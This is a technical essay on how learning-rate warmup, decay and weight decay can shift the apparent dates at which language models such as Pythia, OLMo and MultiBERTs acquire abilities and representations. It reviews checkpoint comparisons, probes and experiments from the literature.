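The usual approximation of the variance for small learning rates, $\eta\sigma^2/(2h)$, is too low by a factor of $2/(2-\eta h)$. The true variance is about 5% larger than the approximation when $\eta h$ is 0.1, and twice as large when $\eta h$ is 1. In *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) derive the exact distribution, with and without momentum, and report that the scatter can be much larger than continuous-time theory predicts.

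The scatter also depends on batch size. According to *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), which treats the case of many weights, the variance of the gradient noise is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. The developers of LLM-jp-4 quadrupled the batch size of the 8B model at an unchanged peak rate, which by the formula above would cut the scatter to a quarter. Adam weakens this effect because it divides by the typical size of the gradient. If noise makes up most of the gradient, the scatter under Adam is proportional to $\eta\sigma$, so quadrupling the batch size only halves it.

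This can change an onset date. Suppose a model's accuracy on some test is 90% minus $100x^2$ percentage points. Its average score is then 84.7% at the higher learning rate and 89.5% at the lower one. A researcher who counts the ability as learned once accuracy reaches 88% would date it to the decay, even though the average weights did not change.

#### The river valley

Real networks have directions in which the loss is steep and others in which it is nearly flat. Wen and colleagues, in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, propose that the pretraining loss is like a river valley. The walls are steep, and the floor slopes gently downwards along the river. Their simplest example is

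$$L(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12\,\gamma\, x_1^2 - x_2$$

Across the valley, $x_1$ behaves like the noisy weight above. Along the river, the slope is constant and $x_2$ advances by exactly $\eta$ at every step, so the distance travelled is the sum of the learning rates. Wen and colleagues prove that, for a straight river with noise only across it, progress is approximately determined by this sum, and the extra loss from bouncing between the walls is approximately proportional to the current rate. A high constant rate therefore makes fast progress, but part of that progress shows up in the loss only when the rate decays.

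They looked for this shape in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. One run kept the learning rate constant up to 25 billion tokens, while a second branched off at 20 billion and lowered the rate over the next 5 billion. For each run, they measured the loss along the straight line between the weights at 20 and 25 billion tokens. With a constant rate, the loss was lower between the two checkpoints than at either one, as it would be if they sat on opposite walls of a valley. With decay, the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second.

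*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports the same smooth fall between checkpoints from before and after a decay. Training and validation losses closely tracked the learning rate as it fell. Averaging the weights of a constant-rate run recovered part of the drop without any decay, which fits the idea that much of the drop comes from scatter. In a 1-billion-parameter model, some but not all benchmark scores rose at the start of the decay. A decay can therefore shift the onset of a behaviour, but a researcher can't tell from the loss curve alone which behaviours it shifts.

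The river valley is only one explanation of the drop in loss. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) finds a similar sudden drop in a mathematical bound for convex losses, derived without assuming a river valley. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* calls the mechanism poorly understood. The practical warning applies whichever explanation is right, because in all of them the measured loss falls as the learning rate falls.

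The model also makes some ordinary progress during a decay. In phase 1 of the 8B LLM-jp-4 run, the 100,000 steps of decay add up to about 33,000 steps at the peak rate, or roughly 1% of the total. If a score jumps there, the loss of scatter is a more likely cause than 1% more progress.

Wen and colleagues also suggest which predictions should benefit. They built a toy language of cities and residents' names, in which the model learns how common each name is in each city. At the best solution, the curvature of the loss for a city is

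$$U = 1 - \sum_j P_j^2$$

where $P_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$. If everyone has the same name, $U$ is 0. If 90% have one name and 10% another, it is 0.18, and with ten equally common names it is 0.9. Predictable names therefore correspond to the flat river and unpredictable ones to the steep walls. In their experiments, the constant stretch taught the model the predictable names, and the decay mainly improved the unpredictable ones. If this carries over to real text, a test of facts with one right answer should depend less on the decay than a test of how well the model spreads its probability over several plausible words.

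In a cosine run, the scatter shrinks gradually from soon after warmup, so there is no sudden drop for a researcher to notice. One reason *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives for avoiding the cosine is that any intermediate checkpoint has already gone through part of the decay. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) used a constant rate, with no warmup or decay, to measure in a single run how loss changes as a model repeats its training data. Otherwise, checkpoints with different numbers of repetitions would have been at different points of the schedule. The researchers accepted a higher loss in exchange.

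### Drift between checkpoints

Many studies compare checkpoints with each other instead of scoring each one on a test. They might measure how similar neighbouring checkpoints are, or how similar each checkpoint is to the final one, and conclude that a layer has stabilized once the similarity is high.

A falling learning rate by itself raises similarity scores between neighbouring checkpoints. Over a fixed number of steps, the distance the weights move is proportional to the rate, whether successive updates point the same way or in random directions. From just after warmup to the end of a Pythia run, the distance the weights can move between neighbouring checkpoints falls about tenfold. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two sets of weights, makes the change look larger because its gap from 1 shrinks about a hundredfold. If the weights move at right angles to their current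 direction by 14% of their length, their similarity to the previous checkpoint is 0.990, and if they move by 1.4%, it is 0.9999.

This would happen even in a model that had stopped learning. In the one-weight example, the squared distance between two checkpoints far apart in training averages $2V$, which is 0.105 at the higher learning rate and 0.010 at the lower.

During warmup the effect is reversed. Between steps 128 and 256 of a Pythia run, the cumulative learning rate grows by the equivalent of 17 steps at the peak rate. It grows by 69 from step 256 to 512, by 258 from 512 to 1,000, and by 935 from 1,000 to 2,000. A plot of the change from one checkpoint to the next would therefore rise steeply through the warmup even if nothing special happened.

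Measuring similarity to the final checkpoint has a related problem. Only 11% of Pythia's cumulative learning rate falls in the last third of its steps, or 8% if the library clamped the cosine at the minimum learning rate. Throughout that third, the weights must therefore be close to their final values, relative to how far they could move earlier.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The researchers built a dictionary of typical activations for each layer except the last, at every 10,000th step, and compared each dictionary with the one from the end of training. For the first two layers, the similarity converged to 1 in the last third of training, when the schedule allows little change. No other layer converged, and deeper layers were less similar to their final state at the second-to-last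 checkpoint. All layers had the same learning rate, so the schedule can't explain the difference between them, but it may partly explain when the first two converged.

Evidence that a model's representations have stabilized is more convincing if the stability begins while the learning rate is high. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), plots of a model's internal representations at six checkpoints look essentially fixed after the first 15% of training, while the loss keeps falling and accuracy keeps rising. If the learning rate followed a cosine decay to 10% of its peak, it would still be at about 95% of the peak at that point, so the decay would be very unlikely to explain the stability.

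The same study measures similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities between inputs:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle_F}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}$$

$K$ holds the similarity of every pair of inputs, computed from one set of activations, and $L$ holds the same for the other set. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator removes the overall scale. Rotating all the activations together leaves these similarities unchanged, so CKA can stay at 1 while every number in the activations changes. The same rotation would show up as drift in a direct comparison of weights or activations.

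### Weight norms and rotation

Weight decay ties the size of the weights to the learning rate. The norm of a weight vector is its length. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, work out where it settles under AdamW. They assume that noise dominates the gradients, so that the updates amount to a random walk. Weight decay multiplies the vector by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, which lowers its squared norm by a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$. The gradient updates are at right angles to the vector on average and add about $\eta^2 C$ to the squared norm, where $C$ is the number of weights in the vector. The norm stops changing when the loss equals the gain:

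$$2\eta\lambda\,\lVert w\rVert^2 = \eta^2 C \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{\eta\, C}{2\lambda}}$$

A tenfold lower learning rate leads to a norm about 3.2 times smaller, if training lasts long enough. When a study finds that norms shrink late in training, the learning-rate schedule is therefore a simpler explanation than the model simplifying its solution.

The adjustment is slow, taking about $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps for the gap between the squared norm and its final value to fall to 37% of its initial size. With the typical $\lambda$ of 0.1, that is 5,000 steps at a rate of $10 \times 10^{-4}$, the highest peak in Pythia, and about 42,000 steps at $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, the lowest. At a tenth of the lowest peak, it would take more than 400,000 steps, nearly three times the length of a Pythia run. In an image classifier trained with a cosine decay, Kosson and colleagues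 found that the weight norms could not shrink as fast as their equilibrium values did late in training.

The norm also affects how quickly the vector changes direction, since an update of a given length turns a short vector further than a long one. In equilibrium, the average turn per step is

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}$$

where $\beta_1$, usually 0.9, determines how far back Adam's average of the gradient reaches. For $\eta = 10 \times 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this comes to about 0.19 degrees. A tenfold cut in the rate eventually reduces it to 0.06 degrees. If the norm has had no time to shrink, the turn falls tenfold instead, to 0.02 degrees, so the lag makes late checkpoints look even more stable. Early in training the opposite can happen. Weights that start below their equilibrium norm turn faster than the learning rate suggests, even with a warmup, which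 is another reason to distrust a clock based on the learning rate alone.

The derivation is exact only if the length of a weight vector doesn't affect the network's output. Standard transformers don't meet this condition, but Kosson and colleagues found that the rotation in GPT-2 was still often close to the predicted value.

Rotation matters for any instrument that a researcher carries from one checkpoint to another. A linear probe multiplies the activations $h$ by a learned direction $w$ and classifies by the result, $w \cdot h$. Suppose that further training rotates all the activations by a matrix $Q$ and that later layers adjust, so the model behaves as before. The old probe now computes $w \cdot Qh$, which may be meaningless. A probe trained afresh can learn the direction $Qw$ instead, and since rotations preserve dot products,

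$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w \cdot h$$

the new probe is as accurate as the old one used to be. If the property lies along a single direction and the rotation turns it by 60 degrees, the old probe receives half the signal. At 90 degrees it receives none, and a researcher would conclude that the model had lost the information. Refitting also corrects for a change in scale, which would otherwise move activations across the old probe's decision threshold.

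Refitting a probe at each checkpoint can compensate for part of the noise in the weights. The noise displaces a checkpoint's weights by the same amount for every input, so a probe trained on that checkpoint can adapt to the displacement as long as the classes stay separable. The loss and the model's own answers are measured without refitting, so they don't get this correction.

The logit lens, which reads hidden states through a readout, has the same weakness as a fixed probe when the readout comes from another checkpoint. He et al. took hidden states from Pythia-1B at step 1,000 and tested whether they favoured the right verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Accuracy was 80.0% with the model's own readout and 92.5% with the readout from the end of training. The gain could mean that the hidden states already contained information the step-1,000 readout didn't use, but it depended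 on how the final readout was oriented. When they rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%, where guessing gives 50%. This doesn't rule out the extra information, because the rotation finds the best match over the whole vocabulary and may misplace the few verbs in the test.

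## Do early transitions in Pythia and similar models follow the warmup?

Pythia reaches its peak learning rate at step 1,430, after 3.0 billion tokens. Several well-known early changes in language models happen around the same point, including the formation of induction heads and the move from predicting by word frequency to predicting from context. The rising learning rate may determine when these changes happen. But a model that starts from random weights makes its largest gains early under any schedule, and warmups also come early, so the changes and the warmup would overlap somewhat even if they were unrelated.

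### Induction heads

The standard account of when induction heads form comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed 34 transformers through training. It measured how much context helps a model by comparing the model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 in a short stretch of training, which the paper calls the phase change. Induction heads formed during the same stretch, and the loss curve showed a visible bump.

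The article's main text places the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while its technical details give 1 to 3 billion for the small models, which have one to six layers. At Pythia's batch size, these ranges correspond to steps 1,192 to 2,384 and steps 477 to 1,430.

Olsson and colleagues are also inconsistent about the schedule. In the main text, they write that the phase change doesn't appear to coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate, warmup or weight decay. But according to the technical details, the small models warm up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so their learning rate is at two thirds of its peak when the phase change begins and reaches the peak partway through the change.

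The full-scale models, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, are less useful here because their description doesn't include a warmup length and each has only 14 or 15 snapshots, with the step number doubling from one to the next. One snapshot falls at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, or later in the two largest models, whose batch size grows.

Two comparisons show that reaching the peak rate isn't enough to cause the phase change. One-layer models never go through it. Olsson and colleagues expected this, because an induction head has to find a token by what came before it, and it normally relies on a head in an earlier layer to copy that information forward. They then built a "smeared key" model that doesn't need the earlier head. An attention head compares the current token with a vector for each earlier token, called its key, and in the modified model each key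 is a mixture of two neighbouring ones:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}$$

The model learns the proportion $\sigma(\alpha)$ for each head. With this change, a one-layer model did go through the phase change, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model trained the same way. When the phase change happens therefore depends on how hard the circuit is to build, and it may also depend on the schedule.

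The cumulative learning rate gives a rough idea of how large that effect could be. The table shows when the small models would go through the phase change if it began and ended at fixed cumulative rates. These predictions are calculated from the published dates and assume a constant learning rate after warmup.

| Warmup | Phase change begins | Phase change ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75B tokens | 0.71B | 2.63B |
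| 1.5B tokens (actual) | 1B | 3B |
| 3.0B tokens (same as Pythia) | 1.41B | 3.75B |

The small models have a snapshot every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, so even the smallest of these shifts would span several snapshots. But Olsson and colleagues list only comparisons between architectures, sizes and datasets. For example, training on books alone left the phase change much the same, but that doesn't show whether the warmup affects it.

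A direct test could take little compute. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) trained several GPT-2 models on 10 billion tokens each, at about 70 hours per run on a single graphics card. It saved a checkpoint every 0.5 billion tokens over most of the run, about four times as often as Pythia does around the end of its warmup. A few such runs that differed only in warmup would show whether changing the warmup changes when induction heads form. The paper left out BLOOM because its public checkpoints probably begin after the transition.

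### Circuits and word statistics in Pythia

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracks heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads normally rely on. In Pythia-14M, these heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in runs with different random seeds, so the seed has little effect on the timing, at least at the resolution of the checkpoints. If the runs share a warmup, though, comparing them can't show whether the warmup affects the timing.

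The same problem affects comparisons between model sizes, because every Pythia model warms up over the same 1,430 steps. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna, Yu and Biderman, 2024) studies circuits in Pythia during training. A circuit might appear at the same step in a small and a large model because both need the same amount of text, or because both were at the same point in the warmup. He and colleagues add that the study computes some of its attention-head scores through the readout. A change in such a score can come from the head or from the readout, which is still changing quickly at this stage.

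The move from unigram to bigram prediction is well known but hard to date. A model that predicts from unigram statistics uses only how often each token occurs, while one that predicts from bigram statistics also uses the token just before. He and colleagues cite Chang and Bergen's 2022 work on word acquisition for the order of these two stages. The order is safer to rely on than the date, because a schedule that speeds up all learning equally makes both stages come sooner but doesn't swap them.

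Other work gives a rough date for the unigram stage. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that trained models encode overall token frequency along a single direction. In the Pythia models it tested, this encoding was about as poor as a uniform guess before training and nearly perfect within a few thousand steps. This timing is too coarse to show whether the unigram stage came before or after step 1,430.

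*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tests models on random sequences that match the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams) or pairs of tokens (bigrams) in Pythia's training data. If a model's loss falls from the beginning of a sequence to its end, the model is adapting to the statistics of that sequence. Pythia-12B adapted somewhat to unigram sequences by step 1,000, but to bigram sequences only after step 8,000.

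The second of these dates is well after warmup, when the cumulative clock depends much more on the peak rate than on the warmup. Halving Pythia's warmup would move an event from step 8,000 to about step 7,640, while quadrupling the peak rate would move it to about step 2,540. The test also measures adaptation within a text, not the model's first use of bigram statistics in ordinary prediction.

Studies often use widely spaced checkpoints for this period. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) evaluates Pythia at steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, and a group of GPT-2 models at steps 400, 800, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. A phase can therefore appear to begin at the same checkpoint in two models even if one reaches it after nearly twice as many steps as the other. This doesn't undermine a claim that models go through the same phases,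 but the schedule could still have a sizeable effect on when those phases begin.

### When the readout reorganizes

He et al. provide the most direct evidence on the warmup, because they examined public checkpoints and also trained their own models with different schedules. They study the readout, which has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary.

For each model, they fitted a dictionary of directions, called features, to these rows at 32 checkpoints. The sum of a few features approximates any row at any checkpoint. A feature keeps its identity throughout training, but its direction and strength can change.

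They then measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far features rotate and how much their strengths change, and looked for the window in which all six were high together. To see whether this could happen by chance, they shifted the six curves in time independently and recalculated the score, 200 times per model. They also redrew the set of features at random 400 times to see whether they got the same window.

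| Model | Window (steps) | p value | Redraws with the same window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 512 to 1,600 | 0.005 | 370 of 400 |
| Pythia-1B | 512 to 1,600 | 0.005 | 283 of 400 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 512 to 1,600 | 0.04 | 222 of 400 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,000 to 28,000 | 0.12 | 399 of 400 |

With 200 shifts, the lowest p value the test can give is 0.005. The result is also stable across dictionaries. He and colleagues fitted 21 dictionaries to Pythia models with different settings and seeds, and 20 gave the same window while one gave the next.

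The Pythia window contains the end of the warmup, but the method is too coarse to date the reorganization that precisely. Each candidate window starts at a checkpoint and ends at roughly 3.2 times that step. Of the 24 candidates for Pythia, the two that start at steps 512 and 1,000 both contain step 1,430, where the warmup ends. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the data show only that the changes coincide somewhere between steps 512 and 2,000. For the 6.9B model, about a third of the redraws gave a window of steps 9,000 to 28,000 instead, long after warmup.

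A high learning rate alone doesn't explain the window. The score measures change relative to the logarithm of the step number, and on that scale the cumulative learning rate grows fastest around step 60,000. If the score only reflected how far the weights could move, it would peak there. He and colleagues also measured the readout's movement without a dictionary and found that it moved most between steps 128 and 512, when the learning rate was still below 40% of its peak. The readout moves a lot early on because it has a lot to learn, even though each update is small.

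#### The same window at three sizes

The three Pythia models share a warmup but have different peak learning rates. The 160M model peaks at $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$, the 1B model at half that and the 6.9B model at a fifth of it. If the readout reorganized at a fixed cumulative learning rate, a change at steps 512 to 1,600 in the 160M model would happen at roughly steps 1,100 to 5,200 in the 6.9B model. He et al. found the same window in both, which looks like evidence that the cumulative learning rate doesn't determine the timing.

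But the models also differ in width. A hidden state has 768 numbers in the 160M model, 2,048 in the 1B model and 4,096 in the 6.9B model, and a token's score is a sum with one term per number. If every weight in a row moves by the same amount, the score can change about five times as much in the largest model as in the smallest. Multiplying the peak rate by the width gives 0.46, 0.61 and 0.49 for the three models, so their scores can change at similar speeds.

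This calculation is not from He and colleagues, and it ignores differences in the typical size of the hidden states. It suggests that a shared date is compatible with the cumulative clock, but a shared date also fits the simpler idea that the readout reorganizes after a certain amount of text, whatever the schedule. Comparing model sizes therefore can't distinguish the two explanations.

#### Word categories

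He and colleagues also used probes to test what the rows encoded. The probes covered 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. They counted a category as readable once the probe's accuracy was at least 55%, and at least five percentage points higher than in the untrained model, for three consecutive checkpoints.

In Pythia-160M, the median category became readable at step 256, and all 35 were readable by step 1,000. In Pythia-1B, the median was step 512 and the last category became readable at step 2,000. Some of the probe's success could come from having one variant of a word, such as "dog", in its training data and another, such as "Dog", in its test data. Keeping such variants on the same side of the split did not change the early rise, but one category in each model then never became readable.

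At step 256, the learning rate is at 18% of its peak, so much of this organization appears early in the warmup. A different warmup could still change when it appears. If an event occurs at a fixed cumulative learning rate, halving the warmup would move it from step 256 to step 181, and doubling the warmup would move it to step 362.

### Probe dates and output dates

The date researchers assign to an ability in this period also depends on whether they measure it through the readout. He and colleagues also tested Pythia-6.9B on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512, a probe on the last hidden state identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, up from 60% in the untrained model. The model's own output favoured the right verb only 50% of the time, which is chance. With readouts from other intermediate checkpoints, it did so at most 49% of the time.

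The model's own output had started to improve by step 1,000, and by step 2,000 both the output and the probe were at 100%. A researcher using a probe would date subject-verb agreement to step 512 or earlier, and one looking at outputs would date it to about step 1,000. Both dates are in the warmup, when the learning rate is still low, so the 488 steps between them are equivalent to only 258 steps at the peak rate.

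In a second task, the model must identify which of two people receives an object. A probe on the untrained model already reached 93% accuracy, so the probe's high accuracy at step 512 is not evidence that the model had learned anything.

The output doesn't always lag far behind the probe. He and colleagues also tested whether Pythia-6.9B chooses the right pronoun in sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself". At step 512, the probe was right 63% of the time and the output 48%. By step 2,000, they had risen to 85% and 90%. But after phrases such as "The author that admires the senators", Pythia-1B's output is still right only 79% of the time at the end of training, although the probe makes almost no mistakes. The warmup can't explain gaps that last for the entire run.

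He and colleagues also tried decoding hidden states from early checkpoints with readouts from later ones. On text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered Pythia-1B's loss by 1.50 nats at step 256 and by 0.15 nats at step 512. This suggests the readout lagged behind the rest of the model. But English made up only 2.3% of the predictions they scored, while most of Pythia's training data is in English. For English alone, even the best alternative readout lowered the loss by only about 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512. The lag therefore seems small for ordinary English prediction, though it is large for subject-verb agreement.

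### Changing the readout's learning rate and the warmup

To find out what sets the readout's timing, He and colleagues trained four models with 31 million parameters. The models had the same starting weights and saw the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data in the same order. Each run lasted 4,769 steps and followed Pythia's schedule, with a peak learning rate of $10 \times 10^{-4}$. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of, equal to or four times the normal rate. The fourth used the normal readout rate but a warmup of 715 steps instead of 1,430.

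He and colleagues measured timing by the median step at which features are strongest and by the checkpoint at which feature strengths have changed most since the previous checkpoint. The table compares their results with the dates that the cumulative clock gives with the baseline run as the reference. The clock dates were calculated from the schedules and don't appear in the paper. The last row shows a fifth run that He and colleagues trained but left out of their comparison.

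| Run | Median peak: clock | Median peak: observed | Largest change: clock | Largest change: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout rate × 0.25 | 128 | 128 | 2,181 | 2,048 |
| Baseline | reference | 64 | reference | 1,024 |
| Readout rate × 4 | 32 | 32 | 512 | 512 |
| Warmup of 715 steps | 45 | 64 | 724 | 1,024 |
| Warmup of 5,720 steps | 128 | – | 2,048 | – |

The results for the readout's learning rate fit the clock well. Under the clock's square-root rule for events during warmup, quadrupling the rate should make an event happen in half the time, and both measures roughly follow this rule.

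The fit is less exact than it looks in the table, because most of the checkpoints are at powers of two. A median that moves from step 128 to step 32 could have moved by any factor between 2 and 8. The clock gives a factor of 4 for this sixteenfold difference in learning rate. The factor would be 1 if the rate had no effect, and 16 if the date were inversely proportional to the rate. The experiment rules out both of these, but it can't confirm the square-root rule precisely.

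Halving the warmup did not change either measure. He et al. conclude that the timing is unchanged "on our checkpoint grid". The qualification matters because the clock predicts that the median peak moves only from step 64 to step 45, and checkpoints at doubling steps reveal a shift that small only about half the time.

The other measure has the same weakness. A change at step 724 falls between the checkpoints at 512 and 1,024, so it would count towards step 1,024 just as before. The baseline value is also uncertain. For each run, He and colleagues fitted three dictionaries, and with one of the baseline dictionaries the largest change came at step 2,048.

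Measurements that don't depend on the position of a peak did change with the shorter warmup. At step 1,024, the run with the short warmup had a validation loss 0.52 nats lower than the baseline. By then it had trained for the equivalent of 667 steps at the peak learning rate, compared with 367 for the baseline, so we would expect it to be further along. The share of features that are strong early and then fade rose from 22% to 44%, closer to the 68% in the run with the fast readout. He and colleagues treat these shares with caution because the shares depend on the cutoffs for each class.

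The gap between probe and output also shrank. In these small models, the probe predicted which of four classes, from common to rare, the next token would belong to, and He and colleagues compared this with the model's own prediction. With the short warmup, the gap at step 256 was between those of the baseline and the fast-readout run, and at step 512 it was smaller than both. One would expect this if a shorter warmup speeds up early learning, since it raises the learning rate of every weight, not just those in the readout.

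Each setting had only one run, so chance could account for some of these differences. The final losses were all within 0.06 nats of each other, so the small advantage of the short warmup means little. The early differences are much larger. At step 128, the fast-readout run had a loss 1.20 nats below the baseline and 2.08 nats below the slow-readout run.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about the reorganization in Pythia from the median peak. Peaks in the Pythia models cluster at steps 16 to 128, and these early features fade in the later window. By step 64, the weights have barely moved from their random starting values. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features were strong early and then faded, but the share fell to 0.02% when He and colleagues fitted a dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256. Some of the early peaks may therefore reflect the loss of random starting structure more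 than new learning.

The fifth run could settle much of this. He et al. excluded it because its 5,720-step warmup is longer than the entire run, so the learning rate reaches only 83% of its peak. That is a good reason not to compare its final loss, but it doesn't affect comparisons of events at steps 64 and 1,024, which fall within the warmup. Under the cumulative clock, a warmup four times as long would double both dates, which is one full interval on this checkpoint grid. The checkpoints are public, so another researcher could fit the same kind of dictionary without training a new model. If the median peak stayed at step 64, the cumulative clock would be wrong for the readout. If it moved to step 128, that would show that the warmup does affect the date and that the shorter warmup was too small a change to detect.

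Even then, the result might not carry over to other parts of a model or to larger models. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in the 31M models but only about 10% in Pythia-1B. And induction heads depend on attention weights, which had the same learning rate in all three runs that varied the readout.

### The later window in OLMo-2-7B

He and colleagues looked for a reorganization window in only one model outside the Pythia family, OLMo-2-7B. Its highest score is at steps 9,000 to 28,000, or 1% to 3% of the way through the main stage of pretraining. In Pythia the window runs from 0.4% to 1.1%. He and colleagues describe these as similar fractions of training, but the OLMo window starts almost 18 times as late when measured in steps.

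Whether this counts against the warmup explanation depends on when OLMo-2-7B's warmup ended, which He and colleagues don't report. Ibrahim and colleagues give a usual range of 0.1% to 0.5% of all steps, which would put the end between steps 900 and 4,600. The window would contain the end of the warmup, as it does in Pythia, only if the warmup took up at least 1% of the run. That is possible, since Pythia's warmup took up 1% of its run.

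If the warmup was of ordinary length, the cumulative clock fits poorly here too. Step 9,000 would then correspond to at least 6,700 steps at the peak rate, whereas the Pythia window ends after about 900 such steps. OLMo-2-7B has the same width as Pythia-6.9B, so the clock could match both timings only if OLMo-2-7B's peak rate were about a seventh of Pythia-6.9B's. That would be far below any peak rate in Pythia, MultiBERTs or LLM-jp-4. Differences in architecture, tokenizer or data would more plausibly explain the delay.

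However, the evidence for the window itself is weak. The six kinds of change may coincide only by chance (p = 0.12). The same window appeared in 399 of 400 redraws, but this only shows that it doesn't depend on a few features. The first OLMo checkpoint in the analysis is at step 150, and only four checkpoints fall between steps 9,000 and 28,000. If part of the readout's development happened in the first 150 steps, as the early peaks in Pythia suggest, the analysis could not have detected it.

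## Is the date at which MultiBERTs learn syntax set by their warmup?

The MultiBERTs warm up for 10,000 steps, and their first trained checkpoint is from step 20,000. Two studies from 2023 trained their own BERT models to see what happens before then. In one, most information about syntax became readable between steps 1,000 and 10,000, during the warmup. In the other, attention heads began to follow syntax at around step 20,000, about 10,000 steps after the warmup ended. The studies measured different things in different runs, and neither varied the warmup.

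### Probing the first 20,000 steps

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) found that many scores in the released checkpoints were already close to their final values at step 20,000. They therefore retrained the five MultiBERTs runs that have intermediate checkpoints from their starting weights for 40,000 steps, with the same warmup and peak rate. They saved a checkpoint at step 10, every 100 steps up to step 1,000, and every 1,000 steps after that, which gave them 29 new checkpoints per run before step 20,000.

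They probed each checkpoint for nine tasks. Two are about syntax: parts of speech and dependency relations (such as whether a noun is the subject or object of its verb). The others are named entities, coreference (which words refer to the same thing), semantic tags, topic, sentiment, question answering, and inference between sentences.

For each task and checkpoint, they trained a new linear probe on a weighted average of the model's layers. A probe's score alone can mislead, because a probe can memorize which label usually goes with which word. On the untrained models, the probes for parts of speech and coreference already had F1 scores above 60%. (F1 combines how many of a probe's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.) Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore also measured the codelength, the number of bits it takes to transmit all the labels with the help of the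 probe:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{x,y}\log_2 p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\gamma)$$

The first term is the length of the code for the labels $y$, given the model's activations $x$ and a probe $\theta$. The second is the length of the code for the probe, measured by how far the distribution of its weights, $\beta$, departs from a simple default, $\gamma$. If a model encodes a property consistently, a simple probe suffices and the code is short. Each codelength is reported as a percentage of the untrained model's.

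The steepest improvement on both parts of speech and dependency relations came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The F1 score for parts of speech reached 90% of its final value by about step 10,000. Performance on dependency relations kept improving until around step 100,000, and relations between clauses were among the last to level off.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also tried the larger public suites of the time, but found that scores had converged by the earliest available checkpoint. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues have since studied this early period with the current Pythia models.

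### Half a percent of training

According to the abstract of *Subspace Chronicles*, models acquire syntactic knowledge rapidly "after 0.5% of full training". The MultiBERTs train for 2,000,000 steps, so this is

$$0.005 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000$$

which is the step at which warmup ends. The results support the claim if "after" means "by the time the model has completed". The steep improvement runs from 0.05% to 0.5% of training, while the learning rate rises from 10% of its peak to the peak itself.

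The percentage also depends on how long the developers chose to train. The original BERT trained for one million steps, and step 10,000 is 1% of a run that long. The model would still have learned almost the same things by that step, because the planned length barely affects the learning rate this early.

The coincidence with the warmup doesn't show that the warmup set the date. Part-of-speech scores could have levelled off near step 10,000 because little was left to learn. If the end of warmup had stopped the growth, we would expect scores on all nine tasks to level off together, but named-entity scores were still improving after step 100,000.

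It would also be wrong to conclude that the warmup has no effect. The next table uses the cumulative clock and leaves out the slight decay in the learning rate by step 100,000.

| Step in a run with the MultiBERTs schedule | Learning rate, % of peak | Warmup of 5,000 steps | Warmup of 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 707 | 1,414 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 2,121 | 4,243 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7,500 | 14,142 |
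| 20,000 | 99 | 17,500 | 25,000 |
| 100,000 | 95 | 97,500 | 105,000 |

If the clock is right, halving or doubling the warmup would noticeably change when the steep improvement starts and ends, but both would still fall within the first 1% of training. The date at which dependency relations finish improving would move by at most 5%.

The schedule explains another result poorly. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues treated each probe as a subspace, the set of directions in which the model encodes a property, and measured the angle between the subspaces at neighbouring checkpoints. An angle of 0° means the subspaces are the same, and 90° means they have nothing in common. The angle stayed near 45° between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and was 5° to 20° at the end of training. The researchers note that these changes don't strictly follow the learning rate.

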